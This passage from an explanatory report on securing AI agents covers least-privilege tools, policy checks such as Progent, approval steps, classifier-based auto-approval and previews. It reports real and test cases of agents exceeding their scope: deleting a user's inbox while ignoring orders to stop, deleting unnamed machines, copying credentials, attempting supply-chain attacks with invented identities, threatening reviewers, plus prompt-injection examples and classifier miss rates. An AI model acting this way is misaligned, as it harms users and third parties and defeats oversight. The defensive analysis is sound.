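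The principle is easier to apply to a payroll program, which does the same thing every month, than to an agent, which may need the calendar for one task and the bank account for the next. Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The company can leave out tools the agent doesn't need, such as one that deletes supplier records. It can make other tools read-only, so that the agent can look up a supplier's bank details but not change them. It can give the agent credentials (passwords or keys to other systems) that open only this month's invoices and expire after an hour. The company can also allow payments only to suppliers already on file, cap the daily total, and run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no connection to the company's other computers.

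*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving agents access that is narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a way to grant such access automatically. An employee's role sets the upper limit on permissions, a classifier estimates which ones the current task needs, and company policy rules out dangerous combinations. Limiting credentials works regardless of how well an agent reasons, because the agent can't misuse credentials it doesn't have.

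Such a restriction also keeps working when the model loses track of its instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was very large, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and carried on after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. With read-only access to the mailbox, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them.

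Leaving an out-of-scope option out of the prompt may also keep agents from looking for it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) used a simulation with several agents to compare prompts that listed such an option with prompts that didn't. In one condition where the agents competed and the prompt listed the option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded its scope in all 52 runs. No model exceeded its scope in any run when the prompt didn't list the option. GLM-5's result is weak evidence, though, because it returned empty text in 28% to 35% of its calls in those runs.

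### Checking each call

A company can't remove every tool that could do harm, so it also needs to control how the agent uses the ones that remain. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Software intercepts the tool call before anything executes it.
2. A separate program compares the tool, its arguments and, if it keeps a record, the agent's earlier calls with a policy that the agent can't edit.
3. The program allows the call, denies it or asks a person.
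4. The agent receives either the result of the call or an error message, and the software logs the decision.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, for example that a message may only go to Alice. Progent applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. No language model takes part in this check, so Progent still blocks a forbidden call if an attacker has persuaded the agent to make it.

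It is hard to know what to allow, because a legitimate request and an attack can both arrive as text in an email. In an example by Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first the agent only needs permission to find that email. The email then asks it to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, which requires more permissions. One of the recent messages contains a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in the agent's data to redirect it. The injection tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

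Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. It then checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible argument. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a narrowing if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval. In the example, adding permission to read recent emails and post to Slack is an expansion, while limiting the Slack posts to the user's own account is a narrowing. If the planted text leads the model to propose permission to send emails, the solver detects an expansion, and the user can refuse it.

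### How well it works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks, using GPT-4o (now an old model) both as the agent and to write the policies. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten other settings. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. With other models as the agent, usefulness fell marginally at most.

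A simpler defence asked a model which tools the task required and removed the rest. It did worse than Progent at both preserving the user's task and stopping attacks. An agent had either no email tool or one that could write to anybody, so the defence sometimes blocked the task and sometimes let the attack through. Most of Progent's advantage seems to come from checking the arguments of each tool call, such as an email's recipient.

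Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% attack success rate reflects the quality of the model's policies rather than the solver's guarantee. With a policy that never changed after the first request, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

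All these attacks came from outsiders, whereas many of the harmful actions in other experiments originated with the agent or the user. Progent's check doesn't depend on the reason for a call, but an outsider's goal is usually foreign to the task, like sending the contents of an inbox to a stranger. An agent that oversteps usually stays closer to the task, where the policy is more permissive. If Progent still stopped the same proportion of harmful attempts as it did on AgentDojo, about 2.5% would get through. An agent that attempted harm in 4% of its runs would then do harm in 0.1% of them. Over 200 independent runs, the chance of at least one harm would be about 18%, compared with almost 100% without any safeguard.

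Progent may not prevent harm that the user wants, because Shi and colleagues assume that the user is benign and Progent derives its policy from the user's request. If a founder asks his agent to remove a payment from the accounts, the model may well write a policy that permits it. A company can add fixed rules that no request can override, such as a ban on deleting accounting records, but someone has to think of each rule in advance.

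*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver guards against the second problem as long as whoever approves expansions pays attention. Hand-written rules aren't necessarily worse than generated ones, though. On ASB, rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand stopped every attack, including those that the model's policies let through because the attack tools' names and descriptions were so similar to those of harmless tools.

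A more recent system, *MetaPermit* (2026), uses a language model at a different point, to describe each call in terms of fixed attributes that then determine the access decision. One motive is to make refusals easier to audit than when a model answers only "permit" or "deny", because a person can look up the attributes behind each refusal. But a model again has to interpret each call, so a wrong description can produce a wrong decision.

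### Two payments of $1,000

Progent's rules look only at the call in front of them. In the simulated bank where Llama 3.1 70B split a $2,000 transfer in two, a rule that allows transfers of up to $1,000 would have passed both halves. Stopping the second one requires a record of the first. If S is the total the agent has already sent and L is the limit, the program allows a transfer of amount a only if

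S + a ≤ L

| Call | Limit per call | Total already sent | Limit on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer of $1,000 | Allowed | $0 | Allowed |
| Second transfer of $1,000 | Allowed | $1,000 | Denied |

Progent could imitate this by lowering the limit to zero after the first transfer, which would be a narrowing. A few lines of ordinary code are more reliable, because in Progent a language model would have to propose the change, and Progent first uses a model to check whether the latest call makes an update necessary. No update should be necessary after actions that return no useful information, such as sending an email, and a transfer is probably similar.

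The code should keep one total per account, because with a separate total for each agent, two agents could each send $1,000 from the same account. If two calls arrive at the same moment, both may read a total of $0, so the program should add the amount before the money leaves and subtract it if the transfer fails. The total also needs to reset after a set period. With a limit of $1,000 per day, the agent can lose at most $5,000 in a five-day week, whatever the model's attempt rate.

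The running total also blocks legitimate payments. The bank's policy banned splitting a large payment, but it didn't ban two unrelated $600 payments to different suppliers. A $1,000 limit on the total would block the second. A separate total for each recipient would let both through but would miss a payment split between two recipients. The amounts alone don't show whether two payments belong together, so when the total passes the limit, it may be best for the program to refer the call to a person instead of denying it.

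### Valid calls that are still dangerous

Developers usually have software check that a tool call has the right form, with the expected arguments and no others. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested whether passing this check makes a call safe. They gave models six tools and found that the models used arguments that the tool's description doesn't list 0.93% of the time, while the meaning of a call was unsafe 64.6% of the time. A form check would therefore have passed almost all the calls, though most were unsafe. For example, a call to delete a file may have a valid path that leads to the only backup.

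A stricter system prompt reduced the use of undocumented arguments to 0.60%, but the rate of unsafe calls went from 64.6% to 67.3%. The small rise may be chance. The prompt evidently got the models to keep to the documented arguments more often without making what they did with them any safer. (The 64.6% depends on which requests the benchmark contains, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.)

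Rules about whole categories of action are also too coarse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a scripted day on which an agent takes 18 actions for a user, 11 that her goals require and 7 that go beyond them. Spending money, sending information and deleting things each include actions of both kinds. Forbidding all deletion, for example, would block something the user needs, while permitting it would also permit the overreach. Access to private data is the only category in the script that she could block without losing anything.

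### How often agents exceed their scope

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep when nothing stops them. It uses 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Each task has a list of actions that the principal didn't authorise. The agent can take these actions in the simulated environment, but never needs them to finish the job. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In one run, the agent used the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix.

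Zhang and colleagues tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at low and high levels of reasoning in three harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop). The agents exceeded their scope in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). Runs in which the agent completed the task were about as likely to contain an unauthorised action (19.1%) as runs overall.

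They also compared pairs of similar tasks. In some pairs, the unauthorised action did direct harm in only one version. In others, the agent faced a malicious instruction planted in its environment in one version and a pressure that comes up in normal work in the other. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents exceeded their scope.

| Version of the task | All | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
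|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action does direct harm | 17.9 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Action does no direct harm | 20.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 24.4 | 25.3 |
| Malicious instruction | 17.6 | 11.7 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 24.9 |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5 | 18.4 | 25.1 | 21.6 | 28.7 |

Only Gemini was clearly more careful when the action did harm. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack, so testing a safeguard against prompt injection covers only part of the problem.

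Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and put some pressure on the agent in each. Most everyday tasks probably give an agent less reason to overstep. However, the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions on its lists and misses any others.

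Agents that consulted the principal before finishing exceeded their scope in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may have reduced overreach, since the simulated principal refused unauthorised proposals, but agents that ask may also be more careful in general.

Narrower tools would have prevented some of these failures. A read-only forum tool would have stopped the post. In another run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its workspace, but searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file. An environment that contained only the workspace would have made this impossible.

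Agents overstep their limits more often when they can't succeed any other way. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 security-testing scenarios in which the target lay outside the permitted area, so an agent that respected its limits was certain to fail. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, and the rates differed considerably even between models of very similar skill.

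Telling an agent what it is authorised to do can reduce unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when researchers removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent recognises a familiar kind of sentence instead of working out the limits from the task. A more charitable explanation is that the statement gave the agent information it otherwise lacked. In either case, an owner who leaves the statement out can't rely on the agent to infer its limits.

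Reports from users confirm that the problem occurs outside benchmarks. Among the failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% involved actions beyond the intended scope, and 4.2% involved consequential steps that the agent took without asking. Such reports can't provide a rate per task, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

### Destructive actions by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test closer to real use. OpenAI took coding sessions by its own staff, had either GPT-5.5 or the newer GPT-5.6 Sol continue them with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to grade the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It never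 reached level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which the user identified by name. The model couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. A credential valid only for the named machines would have prevented the substitution.

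In another case, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but not to move credentials. Taking away a tool wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent had access to the credentials. They would have had to expire quickly or be stored somewhere the agent couldn't read.

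OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and partly to its treating anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited as allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, which denies anything not explicitly permitted. A policy outside the model can enforce that default even when the model interprets its instructions permissively.

A separate OpenAI test checks whether a model overwrites a user's changes while working on something else. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi calls this a scary place for performance to go backwards. Both models scored 0.44 for preserving the user's changes and also completing the task correctly. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the newer model, since OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to the prompt and trained GPT-5.6 to manage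 without them.

### An open internet connection

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents far more access than their task required. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download software, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capability. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

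In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

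AISI acknowledges that the conditions were unusually permissive and that the models as tested aren't commercially available. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem to have no solution within its limits. That fault can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

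These conditions make the 10 in 122 a bad estimate of how often agents would do this elsewhere. The argument for least privilege still holds, because the agents needed to download software but the task didn't require them to contact anyone. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough. GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code, is also one of the main places to download software, so access to it would have had to be read-only. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this type of test. It will also require a reason for internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

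### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI has also tested agents in a fully simulated setting. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports the results. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

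OpenAI nevertheless says Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket criticises OpenAI for including the independent results in the system card but leaving them out of the launch announcement. According to Socket, Astra sometimes asked for permission during these tests and carried on without getting it.

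Both sets of results may be correct. An agent may behave well in ordinary programming and badly in a hacking challenge, where the task is to attack something and only the choice of target is wrong. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so they combine propensity with capability. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. The results would almost exactly match AISI's, with no difference in propensity. The harm to victims is the same whichever explains the gap, but the explanation matters for the choice of safeguard, because a more capable model will also get more out of any permission that is wider than necessary.

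### What restriction costs

Restricted agents sometimes can't do their jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rarely used over-privileged tools but left most of its tasks unfinished. Progent lost little usefulness on benchmarks, but those have well-defined tasks and a fixed set of tools. In a company, the agent may need a file that nobody expected it to need, and somebody has to spend time on each refusal. People who face many refusals tend to grant broad permissions to make them stop, and then the policy protects very little.

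General-purpose tools are harder to restrict. A shell, which most coding agents have, runs whatever command the agent writes. A policy can treat it only as a single tool with a single text argument, and there are countless ways to write a command that deletes a file, so rules about the text will always miss some. The restriction has to limit which files, networks and credentials the shell can reach instead. Progent also has a gap when users install it by routing the agent's traffic through it. This avoids changing the agent's code, but it doesn't cover tools that are built into the agent.

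Leaving out a narrow tool can also be dangerous if the agent has a shell, because it may use the shell to do something more drastic. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent without a tool for deleting a single email disabled its whole email program. Giving it that tool would have been safer.

Blocking an action doesn't make the agent less likely to attempt it, and may lead it to look for another way to do it. When Progent refuses a call, its standard error message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the task. This helps when an attacker has misled the agent, because it returns the agent to the user's request. But the same message encourages an agent that is overstepping on its own initiative to look for a route that the policy doesn't cover.

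A low effect rate can also give people false confidence in the model. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 4% of runs and the policy stops 99% of the attempts. Harm then occurs in 0.04% of runs, and the agent may work for months without an incident. If its owner concludes that the model rarely attempts harm and removes the policy, the rate of harm rises a hundredfold, to 4%.

The log of denied calls would have warned him if somebody had read it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* suggests collecting this information deliberately, with a mode that records requests that don't fit the task but doesn't block them. This mode offers no protection while it runs, so it is best suited to simulated tools or actions that the owner can undo.

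## Requiring approval before consequential actions

An agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, and no fixed rule can distinguish all wrong payments from correct ones. An approval step lets the agent keep the tool but holds some of its calls until a person or another system approves them. This works well only if the approver can tell what the call will do and stays attentive.

### How an approval step works

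The software that intercepts an agent's tool calls can hold a call for approval instead of allowing or denying it. Holding makes most sense for calls that are hard to undo, cost a lot or affect people outside the company. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar list for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The list includes deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data elsewhere, turning off logs, and changing jobs that the agent didn't start.

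Holding every call would be a mistake, because each question costs time and attention. Asking pays off when

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the call is harmful, d is the chance that the approver notices, H is the harm and c is the cost of asking. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an interruption costs $1, that 1% of deletions are mistakes and that the approver notices 80% of them. If a lost file would take $20 of work to restore from a backup, asking saves $0.16 on average and isn't worth it. If there is no backup and the loss would be $20,000, asking saves $160. A good trigger therefore depends on whether a backup exists, not just on whether the tool deletes things. The value of d also falls when people have to answer too many questions, so each trivial request makes the important ones less effective.

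Approvers often see little more than the call itself. OpenClaw's dialog box shows the command and its arguments, the folder, the agent's ID, the program's location, and some details of the computer and the policy. It doesn't explain the reason for the command or what the command will change. Someone who reads "transfer $4,800 to account 7731" will probably click "allow". The same person might hesitate if the dialog also showed the invoice and mentioned that the account number had changed yesterday. After approval, the software should execute exactly that call and require a new approval for a different amount or recipient.

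The agent usually continues working after a tool call is refused. Claude Code gives it the reason for the refusal and instructs it to find a safer approach without bypassing the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

An approval request that nobody answers in time should normally count as refused, and in OpenClaw such a request fails. But in an emergency such as a gas leak, where waiting is itself dangerous, the software should pass the request to another person.

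### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February 2026, had set up an approval step only by instructing the agent to wait. According to her posts, which Willison reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox triggered compaction, in which a model summarises a conversation that has become too long and the agent continues from the summary. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction.

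Her screenshots show that she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. A comment in one command described trashing every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Her rule and her orders to stop could work only if the model read and obeyed them, but halting the program on her computer didn't depend on the model.

Accounts of the damage differ. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain. Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but may have missed one.

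Experiments make her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the case 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the rule does not explain every deletion.

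*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same effect across seven models and nine tasks. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was available, but after compaction models broke rules in 30% of runs. Violations rose by about 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and by 6 points for rules against things models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Repeated compaction probably makes the loss worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth.

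The rule's position in the prompt makes a large difference. In a smaller test with three models, Chen put the same rules in the system message, which the software doesn't summarise, and violations didn't rise. This change is easy to make, but it still relies on the model obeying the rules.

A rule enforced by software is different because the program that executes the deletion waits for a click, whatever the model remembers. OpenClaw offers this for commands, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives an example configuration that denies whatever nobody has approved. But a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 describes a default in which commands run without asking. (The default may have been different in February, and Yue may have changed it.)

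Turning approvals on might not have saved Yue's emails either. The approval dialog has an "always allow" button, which adds the program to a list of permitted programs. Her agent searched her mail with a command-line program and apparently used the same program to delete emails. If she had clicked "always allow" for a harmless search, the deletions would probably have gone through without another approval request.

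### A thousand requests a day

Suppose that a company's agents make 1,000 requests for approval a day and that one person spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 30,000 seconds, or eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. Suppose also that ten of the requests are harmful. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, two get through, and if she catches 40%, six do. (All these numbers are invented.)

The reviewer also learns on the job to stop checking requests carefully. Of the 1,000 requests, 990 should be approved, so she would be right 99% of the time if she approved everything. She may not learn of her mistakes for weeks, but she gets a complaint immediately whenever she refuses a harmless request.

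Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests in the example above. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but people can also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

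Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on a coding task. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall refusal rate of 13.6%, between eight and nine of the ten harmful requests in the example would get through.

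The testers probably cared less than they would have at work, because the code wasn't theirs. The decline over a session may also be partly due to careless testers being overrepresented late in the sessions, since someone who clicks through requests quickly gets to the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic, which published the results, was also about to make its own automated approver the default. But a catch rate of 13.6% is low enough to be worrying even if careful professionals would do three times better.

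Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (The Decoder) describes an Anthropic study which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had permitted every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

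### When a model approves

To reduce review fatigue, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a model takes over most approvals in Claude Code. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that newer versions start in it on every plan. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

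The classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check lets most actions through, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

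OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, checks only actions that would leave the agent's isolated environment. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within that environment. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and asked the user in three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer also reads the agent's messages and tool results. This lets it check whether a job number came from a real search or the agent made it up, but it also gives the agent a chance to persuade the reviewer.

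The table shows how often each approver made either kind of mistake.

| Approver and test | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real cases inside Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, commands from the tester study | 11% | no figure |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto-review, OpenAI's own tests | 9.7% | 0.9% |

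The 17% comes from only 52 harmful actions, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 9.7% comes from synthetic cases. Its 0.9% is the share of user-approved actions that were refused, and some of the approved actions may have been harmful. Ji and colleagues wrote their 128 prompts to leave the target or the risk of an action unclear, which makes the task much harder than ordinary traffic. They also found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checked. With these edits included, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions.

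At Anthropic's internal error rates, auto mode would let through about two of the ten harmful requests in the example and block four harmless ones. At the rates from the ambiguous requests, it would let through seven harmful requests and block more than 300 harmless ones. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to how auto mode would perform at a particular company unless its requests resemble those in one of the tests.

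A model could also choose which requests a person reviews. On Anthropic's data, the quick check alone misses 6.6% of harmful actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. In the example, it would flag about 93 of the 1,000 requests, which a person could review in 47 minutes. If she caught 80% of the harmful ones among them, between two and three would get through, slightly more than if she had reviewed all 1,000 and caught harmful ones at the same rate. But about one in ten of the requests she reviewed would be harmful, instead of one in a hundred, and she would have time to look at them properly.

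When one model approves another's actions, it adds little protection if both misread a situation in the same way. Anthropic's own analysis suggests that this happens. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to, which is the same mistake that leads agents to overstep. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Agents may also threaten the agents that review them, though the evidence that such threats work is weak.

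The usual argument for a separate approver is that its job is narrower than the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent working on a task is under pressure to treat a refusal as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer has no task to complete. Human approvers may also be a poor alternative. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands, so adding an average tester as a second check would have caught about 5% of its misses.

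That comparison, however, is with people who had stopped reading rather than careful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant questions, but wants more independent tests and prefers agents that have no harmful tools.

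Replacing the person who clicks "allow" with a classifier also makes it easier for a company to blame the algorithm for a mistake. Kate Crawford, the researcher Ahmed quotes, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies do this.

### Preview, undo, delay and a second approver

An approver can judge a command better after seeing what it does. An agent asked to remove old build files may propose the command `make clean`, which can also delete the source code, depending on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the working environment. A model reads a short report of the effects, then either keeps the result or restores the previous state.

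Wu and colleagues tested whether previewing a command's effects helps an approver, using 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file and 102 safe versions with the same request and command. An approver that read the whole conversation but not the effects let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe ones. With a report of the effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, it let harm through in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the safe commands. In this test, the main benefit of a real preview was that the approver blocked far fewer safe commands.

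On a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, Caper reduced the rate of harm from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely (48.6% compared with 57.4%), partly because it refused or stopped to ask more often.

A preview shows only what happens inside the copy. Caper disconnects the copy from the internet because any message that left it would really be sent. No copy can show how another company's server will respond or how a frightened employee will react to an email. A preview can still show the approver the text of a threat before anyone else reads it.

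Some safeguards let an agent reverse an action after taking it. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows an agent the changes it has made to its files and lets it undo them. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, but 35.3% of the runs still ended in harm, partly because the agent that made the mistake also had to notice it. Some harms, such as those of a military strike, can't be reversed. A company can replace a leaked password but can't make a stranger forget what he read with it. A victim who has read a blackmail threat still knows that somebody holds the secret, even after an apology.

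A delay gives people time to change their minds. A bank can hold a large payment for an hour, and a mail program can keep deleted messages for a month. If the MJ Rathbun agent's posts had been held for a day, its owner could have read the attack on the matplotlib maintainer before it was published. But a delay only helps if someone checks the pending actions, and it can't reverse them once the wait is over.

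Two-person approval requires two people to agree before the call goes through. If each misses 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss 4%. In the example above, the ten harmful requests would then cause 0.4 harms a day instead of two, but the review would take almost 17 hours of work. Two reviewers who each miss 86.4%, as the testers did, would still both miss about 75%. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because an obscure command confuses both people and each may assume the other has checked it.

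Approval from a second person is most useful when the person instructing the agent wants the harm. A landlord who orders his agent to turn off a tenant's heating would approve the tool call himself, so the second approver must have different interests. In the fraud simulation, software that held every notice to investors until the company's lawyer approved it would have stopped the false notice.

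### What laws and military rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article doesn't otherwise require anyone to approve each action, and it sets no limit on how many harmful actions a reviewer may miss.

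These duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would not normally cover an agent that tidies a mailbox. They are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

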